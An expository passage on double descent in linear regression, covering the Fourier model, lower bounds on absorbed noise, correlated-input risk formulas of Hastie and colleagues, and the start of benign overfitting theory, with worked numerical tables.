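| p/D | Risk, n/D = 0.25 | Risk, n/D = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 4.25 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 3.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 3.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
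| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The risk peaks even without noise because the omitted frequencies act as noise. For p above n, the limiting risk without noise is exactly what the Gaussian formula gives for randomly chosen variables. With noise, the Fourier risk is somewhat lower than the Gaussian one because the noise contribution shrinks by the factor 1 − n/D.

### A first descent, but only at the observed points

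The two models differ below the threshold. Under random selection, the risk in the Gaussian model never has two real descents. In the Fourier model without noise, the slope of the risk at p = 0 is proportional to D/n − 2, so the risk falls at first whenever n exceeds D/2. For n/D = 0.75, the risk reaches a local minimum of 0.87 at p/D = 0.32, rises to the peak and then falls to 0.25. With noise, a first descent requires n/D to exceed (1 + σ²)/2.

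This descent has a simple source. The risk counts errors at all D points, including the n points where the analyst has already seen the response. For p below n and no noise, the total splits in the limit into

- (n − p)/D at the observed points
- (1 − n/D) · n/(n − p) at the unobserved points.

Predicting zero at the unobserved points would give an error of 1 − n/D. The fit's error at these points is therefore larger by a factor of n/(n − p), which grows with each added variable, starting with the first. The first descent comes entirely from fitting the observed points better, and it appears in the total error only when more than half of the points are observed.

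The second descent has the same limitation. At p = D, the shortest solution reproduces every observed response and predicts zero everywhere else. No linear method can do better at the unobserved points, because the responses at different points are uncorrelated under this model for β. The risk of 0.75 at n/D = 0.25 is the signal at the 75% of points without data.

It also follows from the formulas of Xu and colleagues that the full fit has the lowest risk of all when σ² < 1, and predicting zero does when σ² > 1. At an observed point the full fit has an error of σ² and predicting zero has an error of 1, and elsewhere their errors are equal. The boundary is therefore the same for every n/D, although Xu and colleagues describe the comparison between the two sides of the threshold as depending on both σ² and n/D.

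The model is more informative when the coefficients are uneven. Xu and colleagues simulated noiseless data with n/D = 0.25 and coefficients that decay with frequency, and added the frequencies to the model in a favourable fixed order. The responses at different points are then correlated, so the data carry information about the unobserved points, and the simulated curve has two real descents.

### Two corrections

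Belkin and colleagues argue that every submatrix of F has full rank because F is a Vandermonde matrix, one whose columns hold successive powers of fixed numbers. Xu and colleagues give a counterexample with D = 4, where rows 1 and 3 and columns 1 and 3 of F form a 2 by 2 block whose entries are all 1/2, so its rank is 1. The claim holds when D is prime, by a theorem of Chebotarev, but it can fail when D is composite, as it is in the original simulation, where D = 1024.

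The failure does not change the limit. Xu and colleagues write the risk with the pseudoinverse, which exists whatever the rank, and show that the lost rank, as a fraction of D, tends to zero. Their proof has a different gap, because it passes from the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues to the average of their reciprocals without separately bounding the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. The physicists' calculation had the same gap until Bai and Yin's theorem closed it. The simulations, with D = 512 and 1024, agree closely with the exact formula for given points and frequencies, but the paper does not compare that formula with the limit at finite D.

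The second correction concerns the limit itself. In the 2020 arXiv text, the noiseless theorem for p above n reads

1 − (n/D)(2 − p(1 − n/D)/(p − n)),

with p where the correct formula has D. The last term is therefore too small by a factor of p/D. At n/D = 0.25 and p/D = 0.5, the printed formula gives 0.875 instead of 1.25, while at p = D the two agree.

The case of one observed row shows which version is right. G is then the sum of p squared absolute values of 1/D each, so G = p/D and its inverse is D/p. The printed derivation gives the average reciprocal eigenvalue as (p/D)(1 − n/D)/((p − n)/D), which tends to 1 as n/D goes to zero. Without the extra factor p/D, it tends to the correct value, D/p. The printed value is also impossible for larger samples. The eigenvalues of G average p/D, so their reciprocals must average at least D/p, which is 2 in the example, but the printed expression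 gives 1.5. Xu and colleagues report that their noiseless limit matches the theorem in the journal version, so the error seems to affect only the arXiv text.

### A floor under the absorbed noise

Two lower bounds on the absorbed noise hold for almost any distribution of the inputs. They come much closer to showing that the peak at p = n is general than one more model with such a peak would.

For p ≤ n, Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved that the absorbed noise is at least

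σ² p/(n − p + 1).

For p ≥ n, Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, proved the counterpart,

σ² n/(p − n + 1).

Both bounds are close to the exact Gaussian values, which have −1 in place of +1 in the denominator. For 40 observations, in units of σ²:

| p | Lower bound | Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 30 | 2.73 | 3.33 |
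| 38 | 12.7 | 38 |
| 40 | 40 | infinite |
| 42 | 13.3 | 40 |
| 60 | 1.90 | 2.11 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The observations must be independent draws from one distribution. The inputs need finite second moments and an invertible second-moment matrix, and the noise variance must be at least σ² at every input. The design matrix must also have full rank with probability one. Below the threshold, this condition means that no hyperplane through the origin has positive probability. Inputs with a density satisfy it, but the physicists' ±1 inputs do not, because two such variables are equal half the time. The input variables need not be independent, symmetric or centred.

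Mourtada's proof uses the leverage h that the new input has when it is added to the n training inputs. The absorbed noise equals σ² times the mean of h/(1 − h). The n + 1 leverages always add up to p, and the new input has the same distribution as the others, so h has mean p/(n + 1). Because h/(1 − h) is convex, its mean is at least its value at the mean of h, which is p/(n − p + 1). Equality would require every input to have the same leverage. Gaussian inputs come close to this in high dimensions, so they are almost the most favourable inputs possible.

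Above the threshold, Holzmüller shows that the absorbed noise is at least as large as it would be after a linear change of variables that makes the second-moment matrix the identity. The rest of the proof uses the same geometry as the Gaussian case, with rows in place of columns. After the change of variables, each diagonal entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ is the reciprocal of a squared length whose mean is p − n + 1. The mean of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the mean, so each entry has mean at least 1/(p − n + 1), and summing the n entries gives the bound.

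At p = n the two bounds agree, and the absorbed noise is at least nσ², so the lower bound on the peak grows in proportion to the sample size. No choice of variables that satisfies the conditions can remove the peak from unpenalised least squares with noisy responses. Holzmüller shows that the conditions cover many nonlinear constructions, including the powers 1, x, x², … of one continuous variable and the outputs of a random neural network with smooth activation functions such as tanh. The conditions can fail for the ReLU activation, which is linear on each side of zero, because a ReLU network may by chance act as a linear map and produce a design matrix of low rank.

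The bounds are not tight near the threshold. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, Holzmüller finds that the absorbed noise is (p − 2)/p times the Gaussian value for p ≥ n + 2, and infinite at p = n if n is at least 2. Holzmüller conjectures that no other inputs absorb less noise, and supports this with neural networks trained to produce features that absorb as little as possible. Far above the threshold, the lower bound is small. For 40 observations and 400 variables it is 0.11σ², so it does not rule out fits that interpolate noisy data with little added error.

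Mourtada showed that least squares is exactly minimax for p ≤ n, meaning that no estimator has a smaller worst-case excess risk over all coefficient vectors. The lower bound therefore applies to the worst case of every method, including ridge regression. A penalty can still reduce the risk when the coefficients are of moderate size, which is the case that matters in practice.

### Inputs that escape the floor

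The lower bound can fail without the full-rank condition, as Holzmüller's counterexample shows. Each input is one of p perpendicular unit vectors, chosen with equal probability. This amounts to histogram regression, which sorts observations into p bins and predicts the average response in each bin. If a bin contains m observations, its average has noise variance σ²/m. If it contains none, the pseudoinverse sets its coefficient to zero, which adds no noise. With 30 observations and 30 bins, the absorbed noise is about 0.49σ², while the bound would require at least 30σ².

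Repeated inputs cause the difference. At p = n some bins are empty and others hold several observations, so the fit averages noisy responses instead of passing through each one. Small singular values amplify noise only if they are nonzero. Those of the empty bins are exactly zero, so the pseudoinverse ignores them. The empty bins still add to the prediction error, because the fit misses all the signal there.

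For p above n, the Fourier model's noise contribution is also below Holzmüller's bound, since it equals (1 − n/D) times the bound's limit. This happens because the model never uses a point twice, so its observations are not independent draws.

The bounds give a minimum height for the curve but do not determine where it is highest. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (Meyer, Yilmaz and colleagues, October 2026) gives a condition under which the peak stays at p = n for correlated variables. The paper applies it to linear regression on measurements from a quantum circuit, but the condition is general. It concerns all pairwise products of the variables after a linear transformation that makes their second-moment matrix the identity. If the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of these products grows more slowly than p, the risk below the threshold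 tends to σ²/(1 − p/n), as for Gaussian inputs. Meyer, Yilmaz and colleagues warn that otherwise the divergence can move unpredictably.

The peak can move if, for example, each Gaussian input vector is multiplied by its own random factor that is zero half the time. About half of the observations then carry no information about the coefficients, and in large samples the typical error peaks near p = n/2. The squared lengths of the inputs vary too much to satisfy the condition of Meyer and colleagues, and the rows of zeros violate the full-rank condition.

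### Peaks by design

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Descent*, showed how much the risk can still vary under the full-rank condition. They reveal the variables one at a time and choose the distribution of each new one. At every p, the response depends only on the variables revealed so far, so no signal is ever omitted. In the simplest case, all the coefficients are zero and the excess risk comes only from absorbed noise.

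For p below n, they prove that adding a variable never lowers the excess risk, whatever the distribution of the inputs. The block formula for an inverse matrix shows why. Let b be the new column, g the least-squares coefficients for predicting b from the old columns X, and a the value of the new variable at a new input x. The variance of the prediction rises by

σ² (a − x·g)²/‖b − Xg‖²,

which cannot be negative. This does not conflict with the first descents in earlier examples, where a new variable lowered the risk by removing omitted signal.

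Above the threshold, away from p = n, an analyst can make the curve rise or fall at each step by choosing the distribution of the added variable. Adding a standard Gaussian variable makes the curve fall. Adding a variable drawn from a mixture of three narrow Gaussian distributions with equal weights, centred at −μ, 0 and μ, can make it rise. The analyst could therefore build a curve with any number of peaks, at chosen places.

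The mixture increases the risk because the training sample can miss its two outer components. With probability 3⁻ⁿ, all n training values of the new variable come from the central component. The fit then gives the variable a coefficient c, whose distribution in such samples does not depend on μ. At a new input, the variable is close to μ or −μ with probability 2/3, far outside the training range, and the prediction error includes c times its value. Because the variable has mean zero and is independent of the rest, this term adds at least 3⁻ⁿ · (2μ²/3) · E[c²] to the risk, where E[c²] is the average over those samples. A large enough μ makes the increase as large as desired, on either side of the threshold.

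The construction is correct, but it is more informative about averages than about typical data. For n = 40, only about one sample in 10¹⁹ is misleading. Almost all of a very large designed increase comes from these samples, so no feasible simulation at that sample size would show it. Modest increases can also occur in ordinary samples, and misleading samples are less rare when there are only a few observations. Chen and colleagues note that complicated curves seldom appear in practice outside constructed examples. They conclude that the U shape and double descent depend on the data and on which solution the algorithm selects, not just on the family of models.

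Their curves are consistent with the lower bounds, which apply because the Gaussian and mixture variables have densities and therefore satisfy the full-rank condition. With 40 observations and 60 variables, the design can raise the absorbed noise without limit but cannot bring it below 1.9σ². As Holzmüller points out, the design can add peaks elsewhere but cannot remove the one at p = n.

### Peaks below the threshold

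Since absorbed noise never falls before p = n, a peak below the threshold needs another cause, such as the order in which the variables enter. In an example with 40 observations, isotropic Gaussian inputs and σ² = 0.04, only the twentieth variable matters, with a coefficient of 1. The risk rises from 1.04 with no variables to 2.03 with 19, because each useless variable adds to the absorbed noise. Adding the twentieth cuts the risk to 0.08, and later variables raise it again towards the usual peak. The early peak occurs with ordinary Gaussian inputs, and the absorbed noise per unit of residual variance follows the 1983 formula throughout.

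A ridge penalty is another possible cause. Sonthalia, Li and Gu (2023), in *Under-Parameterized Double Descent for Ridge Regularized Least Squares Denoising of Data on a Line*, study a problem in which the clean data lie on a line in a high-dimensional space. The analyst fits a linear map, with a ridge penalty, to recover the clean points from noisy versions of them. The error peaks when there are fewer variables than observations, and changing the strength of the penalty moves the peak.

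This result is also consistent with the lower bounds, which apply to least squares without a penalty and with noise in the responses. Here the noise is in the inputs, and the penalty keeps small singular values from dominating at p = n. The result shows that the interpolation threshold reliably indicates the position of the peak only for unpenalised fits.

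## Hastie, Montanari, Rosset and Tibshirani: correlated inputs

An interpolating fit must absorb at least as much noise as Holzmüller's lower bound, whatever the input covariance Σ. Predicting the risk for a particular Σ requires the actual amount of noise absorbed and the amount of signal the fit misses. Hastie and colleagues derived both for large samples in a paper first posted in 2019 and published in 2022. Their main result includes every variable in the fit, so p = D until we return to omitted variables later.

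### Why Σ matters only above the threshold

The inputs are x = Σ^(1/2)z, where z is isotropic. A prediction x·b then equals z·θ with θ = Σ^(1/2)b, so either vector describes the fit. Below the threshold, fitting b or θ by least squares gives the same predictions. Above it, minimum-norm least squares picks the interpolating fit with the smallest ‖b‖², which in terms of θ is θᵀΣ⁻¹θ and so depends on Σ.

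The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_p of Σ are the variances of the inputs along p perpendicular directions. (The subscripts distinguish them from the ridge penalty λ.) If θᵢ is the component of θ along the i-th direction, then

‖b‖² = θ₁²/λ₁ + … + θ_p²/λ_p.

A given θᵢ² adds ten times as much to the squared length in a direction of variance 0.1 as in a direction of variance 1. The shortest solution therefore fits the responses mostly with the directions in which the inputs vary most, whether or not the signal lies in those directions.

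Rotating the inputs preserves lengths, so for Gaussian inputs the error depends only on the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix and on how much of β lies along each eigenvector.

### The assumptions and the isotropic limit

Hastie and colleagues assume that x = Σ^(1/2)z, where the entries of z are independent, with mean zero, variance one and bounded moments of every order. The noise is independent of the inputs and need not be Gaussian. For some constant M, all eigenvalues of Σ and the ratio p/n lie between 1/M and M, and p/n differs from 1 by at least 1/M. The results therefore do not cover the threshold, p = n, or a p far larger than n.

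Hastie and colleagues study the excess risk for the given training inputs, whereas Belkin and colleagues average over those inputs. In the isotropic case, as n and p grow with p/n fixed at γ > 1, the bias and the variance tend to the same limits as those in the exact Gaussian formula. For 40 observations and 100 variables, the limiting variance is 0.667σ² and the exact average is 0.678σ². The isotropic proof also covers identically distributed entries with a finite moment of order slightly above four, so these limits do not require Gaussian inputs.

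Hastie and colleagues also give the limit of the squared length of β̂ above the threshold, which is ‖β‖²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1). This limit falls as γ grows, even where the risk is rising again because the fit misses more signal, so a shorter coefficient vector does not guarantee better predictions.

### The formula for general Σ

For any Σ and p > n, let κ be the positive number that solves

λ₁/(λ₁ + κ) + … + λ_p/(λ_p + κ) = n.

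The left side falls from p to 0 as κ grows from 0, so there is exactly one solution. Write aᵢ for the fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), and let d₂ be the sum of the squares of these fractions. Then the large-size formulas are

- variance = σ² d₂/(n − d₂)
- bias = κ² βᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²β / (1 − d₂/n).

The numerator of the bias is the sum over i of Sᵢ(1 − aᵢ)², where Sᵢ is the variance of the signal along the i-th eigenvector.

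For isotropic inputs, every fraction equals n/p, so κ = p/n − 1 and d₂ = n²/p. The variance is then σ²n/(p − n), and the bias is ‖β‖²(1 − n/p). When p < n, no positive κ solves the equation. Setting κ = 0 gives d₂ = p, no bias and a variance of σ²p/(n − p). These values do not depend on Σ, and this invariance underlies the 1983 formula.

The published paper uses different notation. It describes the eigenvalues by their distribution H, and β by a second distribution G, which weights each eigenvalue by the squared component of β along its eigenvector. In place of κ it has a number c₀ that solves

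1 − 1/γ = ∫ 1/(1 + c₀γs) dH(s).

Substituting κ = 1/(γc₀) turns this equation and the paper's formulas into the ones above. The paper's December 2020 preprint mistakenly omits a factor of c₀ from the variance. Both versions also incorrectly give c₀ = γ(γ − 1) for isotropic inputs, where the equation requires 1/(γ(γ − 1)).

With high probability, the variance formula is off by at most a constant times n^(−1/7), and the bias formula by at most a constant times ‖β‖²n^(−1/7). These bounds shrink very slowly, since n^(−1/7) is still 0.27 at n = 10,000. Hastie and colleagues expect the true order of the errors to be n^(−1/2), and they obtain nearly that rate for ridge regression with a fixed positive penalty.

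### An implicit ridge penalty

The fractions aᵢ have a geometric meaning. In coordinates along the eigenvectors of Σ, the i-th diagonal entry of the projection X⁺X is the share of the i-th direction that the row space retains, and these shares add up to n.

For Gaussian inputs, a short argument gives the size of each share. The i-th column of X is √λᵢ zᵢ, where the entries of zᵢ are independent standard normal variables. Let A be the matrix XXᵀ without this column's contribution. The formula for the inverse after adding one column gives

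share = λᵢqᵢ/(1 + λᵢqᵢ), where qᵢ = zᵢᵀA⁻¹zᵢ.

Because zᵢ is independent of A, qᵢ is close to the trace of A⁻¹ in large samples. Removing one column out of many hardly changes that trace, so all the qᵢ are close to a common value, which we call 1/κ. Each share is then close to λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), and because the shares add up to n, κ must solve the equation above. It also follows that 1/κ is approximately the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹.

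Ridge regression produces the same fractions. If the population were known exactly, minimising (b − β)ᵀΣ(b − β) + κ‖b‖² would multiply the coefficient along the i-th eigenvector of Σ by λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ). Minimum-norm least squares shrinks the signal by the same factors on average, without an added penalty. The strength of the shrinkage depends only on n and the eigenvalues of Σ.

Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, make this comparison exact for the whole formula. They replace the regression with a simpler problem that has one noisy measurement for each direction,

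yᵢ = √λᵢ βᵢ + (ω/√n) gᵢ,

where βᵢ is the component of β along the i-th eigenvector and the gᵢ are independent standard normal variables. Ridge regression with penalty κ in this problem has an excess risk of

(sum of Sᵢ(1 − aᵢ)²) + ω² d₂/n.

The noise level ω is larger than σ, with ω² = σ² + excess risk, because errors in the other directions disturb the estimate of any one direction just as noise does. Solving for the excess risk gives the sum of the bias and the variance above. This feedback produces the divisor 1 − d₂/n and grows without bound as d₂ approaches n.

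### Isotropic inputs absorb the least noise

For given n and p, the fractions a₁, …, a_p add up to n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this sum is at most p times the sum of the squares, so

d₂ ≥ n²/p,

with equality only when all the fractions are the same, which means that all the eigenvalues are equal. The variance σ²d₂/(n − d₂) increases with d₂, so it is smallest for isotropic inputs, where it equals σ²n/(p − n). Unequal eigenvalues always increase the absorbed noise above the threshold. They can still lower the total error, because their effect on the bias can go either way.

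### Two levels of variance

Take 40 observations and 100 variables, with 20 eigenvalues of 1 and 80 of 0.1. The equation for κ is

20/(1 + κ) + 8/(0.1 + κ) = 40,

and its positive solution is κ ≈ 0.236. The fit retains 81% of each large direction and 30% of each small one. This gives d₂ ≈ 20.2 and a variance of about 1.02σ², compared with 0.67σ² for isotropic inputs.

The bias depends on where the signal lies. The table fixes the variance of the signal at 1 and the noise variance at 0.04.

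| Location of the signal | Bias | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Large-variance directions only | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Coefficients of equal size in every direction | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Small-variance directions only | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Isotropic inputs, for comparison | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Predicting zero would have an excess risk of 1. The fit in the third row is slightly worse, even though it recovers 30% of each relevant coefficient. Shrinkage alone leaves an error of about 0.49, and the feedback doubles it. The two-level inputs give a lower excess risk than isotropic ones when at least 44% of the signal variance lies in the 20 large directions.

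Suppose the eigenvectors in this example are the variables themselves, so that 20 uncorrelated variables have variance 1 and 80 have variance 0.1. Analysts often standardise variables by dividing each by its standard deviation. Below the threshold, this does not change the predictions. Above it, standardising does change them, and here it makes the inputs isotropic and the excess risk 0.63 wherever the signal lies. This is a large improvement if the signal lies in the low-variance variables, but it makes the error more than five times as large if the signal lies in the high-variance ones.

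### Alignment and an extra peak

The first version of Hastie and colleagues' paper covered only coefficient vectors with no particular relation to Σ. Two groups removed this restriction in 2020. Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco (2020), in *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition*, treat β as random, with a typical size along each eigenvector of Σ that is a function of the eigenvalue. They show that this loses no generality for Gaussian inputs, because the expected error depends only on the total squared coefficient within each group of equal eigenvalues. According to Hastie and colleagues, Wu and Xu instead let the eigenvalues and the squared components of β converge to a joint distribution. The published theorem of Hastie and colleagues makes weaker assumptions than either and also holds at finite n and p.

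Richards and colleagues analyze a two-level model like the example above, with "strong" and "weak" features. They find that the prediction error can have another peak on the interpolating side of the threshold, where the number of observations n equals the number of strong features. The next table shows this for 20 eigenvalues of 1, 80 small eigenvalues and varying n. The variance is in units of σ², and the bias is for a signal of variance 1 that lies only in the directions with small eigenvalues.

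| n | Variance, small eigenvalues 0.1 | Variance, small eigenvalues 0.01 | Bias, small eigenvalues 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 1.74 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 2.17 | 2.90 |
| 30 | 0.79 | 1.80 | 2.08 |
| 40 | 1.02 | 1.53 | 1.40 |
| 60 | 1.79 | 1.97 | 0.74 |
| 80 | 4.23 | 4.32 | 0.33 |

With small eigenvalues of 0.01, the variance peaks near n = 22, falls until n is a little above 40, and then rises towards the main peak at n = 100. A regression on the 20 large directions alone has its threshold at n = 20, and the small directions act on it roughly as a ridge penalty equal to their total variance. This penalty is 0.8 when the small eigenvalues are 0.01, which is too weak to suppress the first peak, but it rises to 8 when they are 0.1, and the peak disappears. Signal in the small directions acts as additional noise in the regression on the large ones, so the bias also peaks near the same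 n.

Analysts can exploit this effect. Richards and colleagues add many pure-noise variables, with a tuned variance, to a set of strong ones. As the number of noise variables grows, the minimum-norm fit approaches ridge regression on the strong variables alone with the best possible penalty.

The implicit penalty can also be large enough that adding an explicit one increases the error. Richards and colleagues found this for signals that are strong enough and well aligned with the directions of large eigenvalues, as did Wu and Xu. In the example with small eigenvalues of 0.1 and all the signal in the large-eigenvalue directions, the formula shows that this happens when the signal-to-noise ratio is above about 24.

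### Omitted variables

When every variable enters the fit and the inputs are isotropic, increasing γ only makes the problem harder, and the limiting risk is lowest as p/n goes to zero. Hastie and colleagues therefore also study a model in which the analyst observes only some of the relevant variables, and fewer are missing as p grows. For independent inputs, the result is the limit of Belkin and colleagues' theorem, and it also holds for non-Gaussian inputs.

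Hastie et al. let the omitted share of the signal fall as (1 + p/n)^(−a), where a larger a means the early variables carry more of the signal. The next table gives the lowest excess risk, here the risk minus σ², on each side of the threshold for a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 and a total signal variance of 1.

| a | Lowest value for p < n | Lowest value for p > n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, with no variables | 0.92, at p/n = 5.3 |
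| 2 | 0.92, at p/n = 0.21 | 0.82, at p/n = 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.73, at p/n = 0.34 | 0.75, at p/n = 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.44, at p/n = 0.41 | 0.70, at p/n = 1.9 |

The best p exceeds n when the signal is spread over many variables, and is below n when the first few contain most of it. Hastie and colleagues prove that the best p exceeds n whenever the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is greater than 1 and a is at most 1 + 1/SNR, which is 1.2 here. The table shows that this condition is stricter than necessary. Even in the favourable rows, the gain over predicting zero is modest, and the risk increases again once p is large enough.

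For correlated Gaussian inputs, the general formula still applies when some variables are left out of the fit. Σ is then the covariance of the fitted variables, β is the vector of coefficients of the best linear prediction from those variables, and σ² is the residual variance of that prediction. The formula approximates the risk when n and p are large, for any choice of variables and any covariance, provided p is not too close to n.

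### Noisy measurements of a few latent variables

In their latent-space model, a small number d of unobserved variables z determines the response, and each observed variable is a noisy mixture of them:

y = θ·z + ξ, xⱼ = wⱼ·z + uⱼ.

The measurement errors uⱼ have variance 1, and the mixing vectors wⱼ have an average squared length of μ. Hastie and colleagues let the mixtures cover all d latent directions equally. The covariance Σ then has d eigenvalues equal to 1 + μp/d and p − d equal to 1, and β lies entirely in the d large directions. If θ has length one, the noise in a regression of y on x has variance

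σ² = Var(ξ) + 1/(1 + μp/d).

Its second term is the part of θ·z that cannot be recovered from p noisy measurements, even if the relation between y and x is known exactly.

The example below has 5 latent variables, 40 observations, μ = 1 and Var(ξ) = 0.04. The risks come from the exact formula for p < n and from the large-size formula for p > n.

| p | σ² | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.540 | 0.62 |
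| 15 | 0.290 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 0.183 | 0.79 |
| 60 | 0.117 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.088 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 0.052 | 0.079 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.068 |
| Limit of large p | 0.040 | 0.061 |

The risk has a minimum of 0.47 below the threshold, at p = 15. Beyond the threshold it keeps falling as p grows, approaching its lowest value, 0.061, as p tends to infinity. This is the clearest case in which the best p lies above n, and the analyst does not need to know which variables matter.

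The curve keeps falling because each new variable provides another measurement of the same five quantities. As p grows, κ and the five large eigenvalues grow in proportion to p, so the fit retains about 88% of each large direction whatever p is, while each of the other directions absorbs less and less noise. With very many variables, XXᵀ is close to a multiple of μZZᵀ + dI, where Z holds the latent variables of the 40 observations. The minimum-norm fit then makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression on the latent variables with a penalty of d/μ, which is 5 here. If z could be observed directly, ordinary least squares on z would have a lower risk, 0.046, so the measurement errors still add some risk.

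Hastie and colleagues found the same steady decline in their own calculations with 20 latent variables and 400 observations, and simulations matched the formula. For large p, an explicit ridge penalty only increased the error. Montanari (2025) still uses the model in lecture slides as evidence that the fall in error beyond the threshold is general.

### Nonlinear variables

All these results require each input to be a linear transformation of a vector with independent entries. To test how much this matters, Hastie and colleagues construct variables of the form φ(w·z), where z is a Gaussian vector of dimension d, w is a random vector and φ is a nonlinear function. These variables depend strongly on each other. If φ is quadratic, for example, the first 2d variables determine all the others.

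If φ has no linear component, as with a centred and scaled absolute value, the covariance of the variables is close to the identity. In the limit, the variance is the same as for independent isotropic inputs, and so is the bias when averaged over random coefficients. In simulations with 200 observations and d from 100 to 400, the variance followed the predicted curve and did not depend on d. If φ has a linear component, the variance matches that of Gaussian inputs with a covariance like the one in the latent-space model. In both cases, the covariance of the variables is enough to predict the variance of the fit. The proof requires d to grow in proportion to n, and Hastie and colleagues do not expect the result to hold when z has only a few dimensions.

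### Any number of dimensions

The theorem of Hastie and colleagues does not settle which asymptotic regime to use for a given dataset. Cheng and Montanari give the example of an analyst with 1,000 observations and 50 variables, who could treat p as fixed while n grows or as proportional to n. Each choice has its own theory, but existing theory did not cover a third option, in which p grows like n^(2/3). An additive error bound is also uninformative when the excess risk is close to zero, since the error may be larger than the excess risk.

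Cheng and Montanari prove that the same formulas hold with a small relative error, for p much larger than n and even for infinitely many variables. They no longer need a bound on the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, but the total variance of the inputs must be finite, and z must have independent entries with light tails or satisfy a related concentration condition. The result for minimum-norm least squares also requires that the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XᵀX/n is not too small compared with κ, which excludes the neighbourhood of the threshold. They also assume that βᵀΣ⁻¹β is finite, which limits the signal in the low-variance directions, but they consider this condition an artefact of their proof.

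Suppose there are infinitely many variables and the j-th eigenvalue is 1/j². For n = 40, the sum that defines κ has a closed form, which gives κ = (π/81)² ≈ 0.0015 and d₂ = 19.75. The variance is 0.98σ² and tends to σ² as n grows. More generally, if the j-th eigenvalue is j^(−r) with r > 1, then d₂/n tends to 1 − 1/r and the variance tends to (r − 1)σ². The effect of the noise therefore persists as n grows for eigenvalues of this form, although it vanishes for some other spectra.

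### Condition numbers, new populations and repeated inputs

Meyer and colleagues bound the risk above the threshold without assuming independent entries of z, but they require the squared length of Σ^(−1/2)x to be the same for every input. As p/n grows, their bound on the absorbed noise is proportional to the condition number of Σ, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. The bound does not require solving for κ, but the condition number can be a poor guide to the actual risk. With 40 observations, 99 eigenvalues of 1 and one of 10⁻⁶, the condition number is a million, yet the large-size variance is 0.68σ², compared with 0.67σ² for 100 equal eigenvalues. The condition number also does not depend on where the signal lies.

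The formulas assume that new inputs come from the same population as the training inputs. Cheng and Montanari prove their equivalence only for that case, but their simpler problem also suggests what happens when the population changes, because it gives the error in each coefficient separately. In the two-level example with the signal in the large directions, suppose the 80 small variances are 0.1 in the training data and 1 in the new inputs. The excess risk then rises from 0.11 to 0.36, because the larger variances amplify the noise in those 80 fitted coefficients.

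All these theorems also require independent observations, and dependence between observations can move the peak. Suppose 40 observations consist of 20 pairs, and both members of a pair have the same inputs but independent noise. X then has rank at most 20. Least squares gives the same solution as a fit to the 20 pair averages, each with noise variance σ²/2, so the risk for Gaussian inputs peaks around p = 20.

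## Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler: when fitting the noise does little harm

Hastie and colleagues' formulas give the risk for a particular covariance matrix Σ, but they don't readily show which matrices make an exact fit to noisy data nearly harmless. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) asked when the risk of minimum-norm least squares approaches σ², the lowest risk any predictor can have, even though the fit reproduces every noisy response. They call this benign overfitting.

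The isotropic formulas show that when the eigenvalues of Σ are equal, a fit that interpolates noisy data can have small excess prediction error only if the signal is negligible, because a p large enough to keep the absorbed noise low makes the fit miss most of the signal. The eigenvalues therefore have to be unequal in a particular way.

Bartlett and colleagues write the inputs as Σ^(1/2)z, as Hastie and colleagues do, and assume that the entries of z are independent and sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian variable. The noise is also sub-Gaussian, with mean zero and variance at least σ² at every input. The inputs may have infinitely many dimensions, and the results hold at finite n with no restriction on p/n, but the bounds contain unspecified constants.

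### Two effective ranks

Put the eigenvalues in decreasing order, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and call everything after the first k the tail. Two numbers measure how many directions share the variance in the tail:

- r_k = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁
- R_k = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …).

If the tail has m equal eigenvalues, r_k and R_k both equal m. In general, r_k ≤ R_k ≤ r_k². For example, with one eigenvalue of 1 and 99 of 0.1, r₀ is 10.9 and R₀ is 59.7.

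The split index k* is the smallest k for which r_k ≥ Cn, where C is a constant above 1 that depends only on the tails of z. This index counts the large directions. Once we set them aside, each remaining direction has at most 1/(Cn) of the remaining variance.

### The bounds

If k* exceeds a certain fixed fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ², so overfitting is not benign. Otherwise the absorbed noise is of order

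σ² (k*/n + n/R_k*).

The lower bound holds on average over training samples. The upper bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ and has an extra factor of ln(1/δ). For the missed signal, the upper bound is a constant times

‖β‖² λ₁ · max{ √(r₀/n), r₀/n, √(ln(1/δ)/n) }.

The total variance of the inputs is λ₁r₀, so if λ₁ = 1, this term is small when that variance is small compared with n. Bartlett and colleagues show that some condition of this kind is necessary, up to a logarithmic factor, for the result to hold for every β. They therefore call a sequence of covariance matrices benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_k* all tend to zero.

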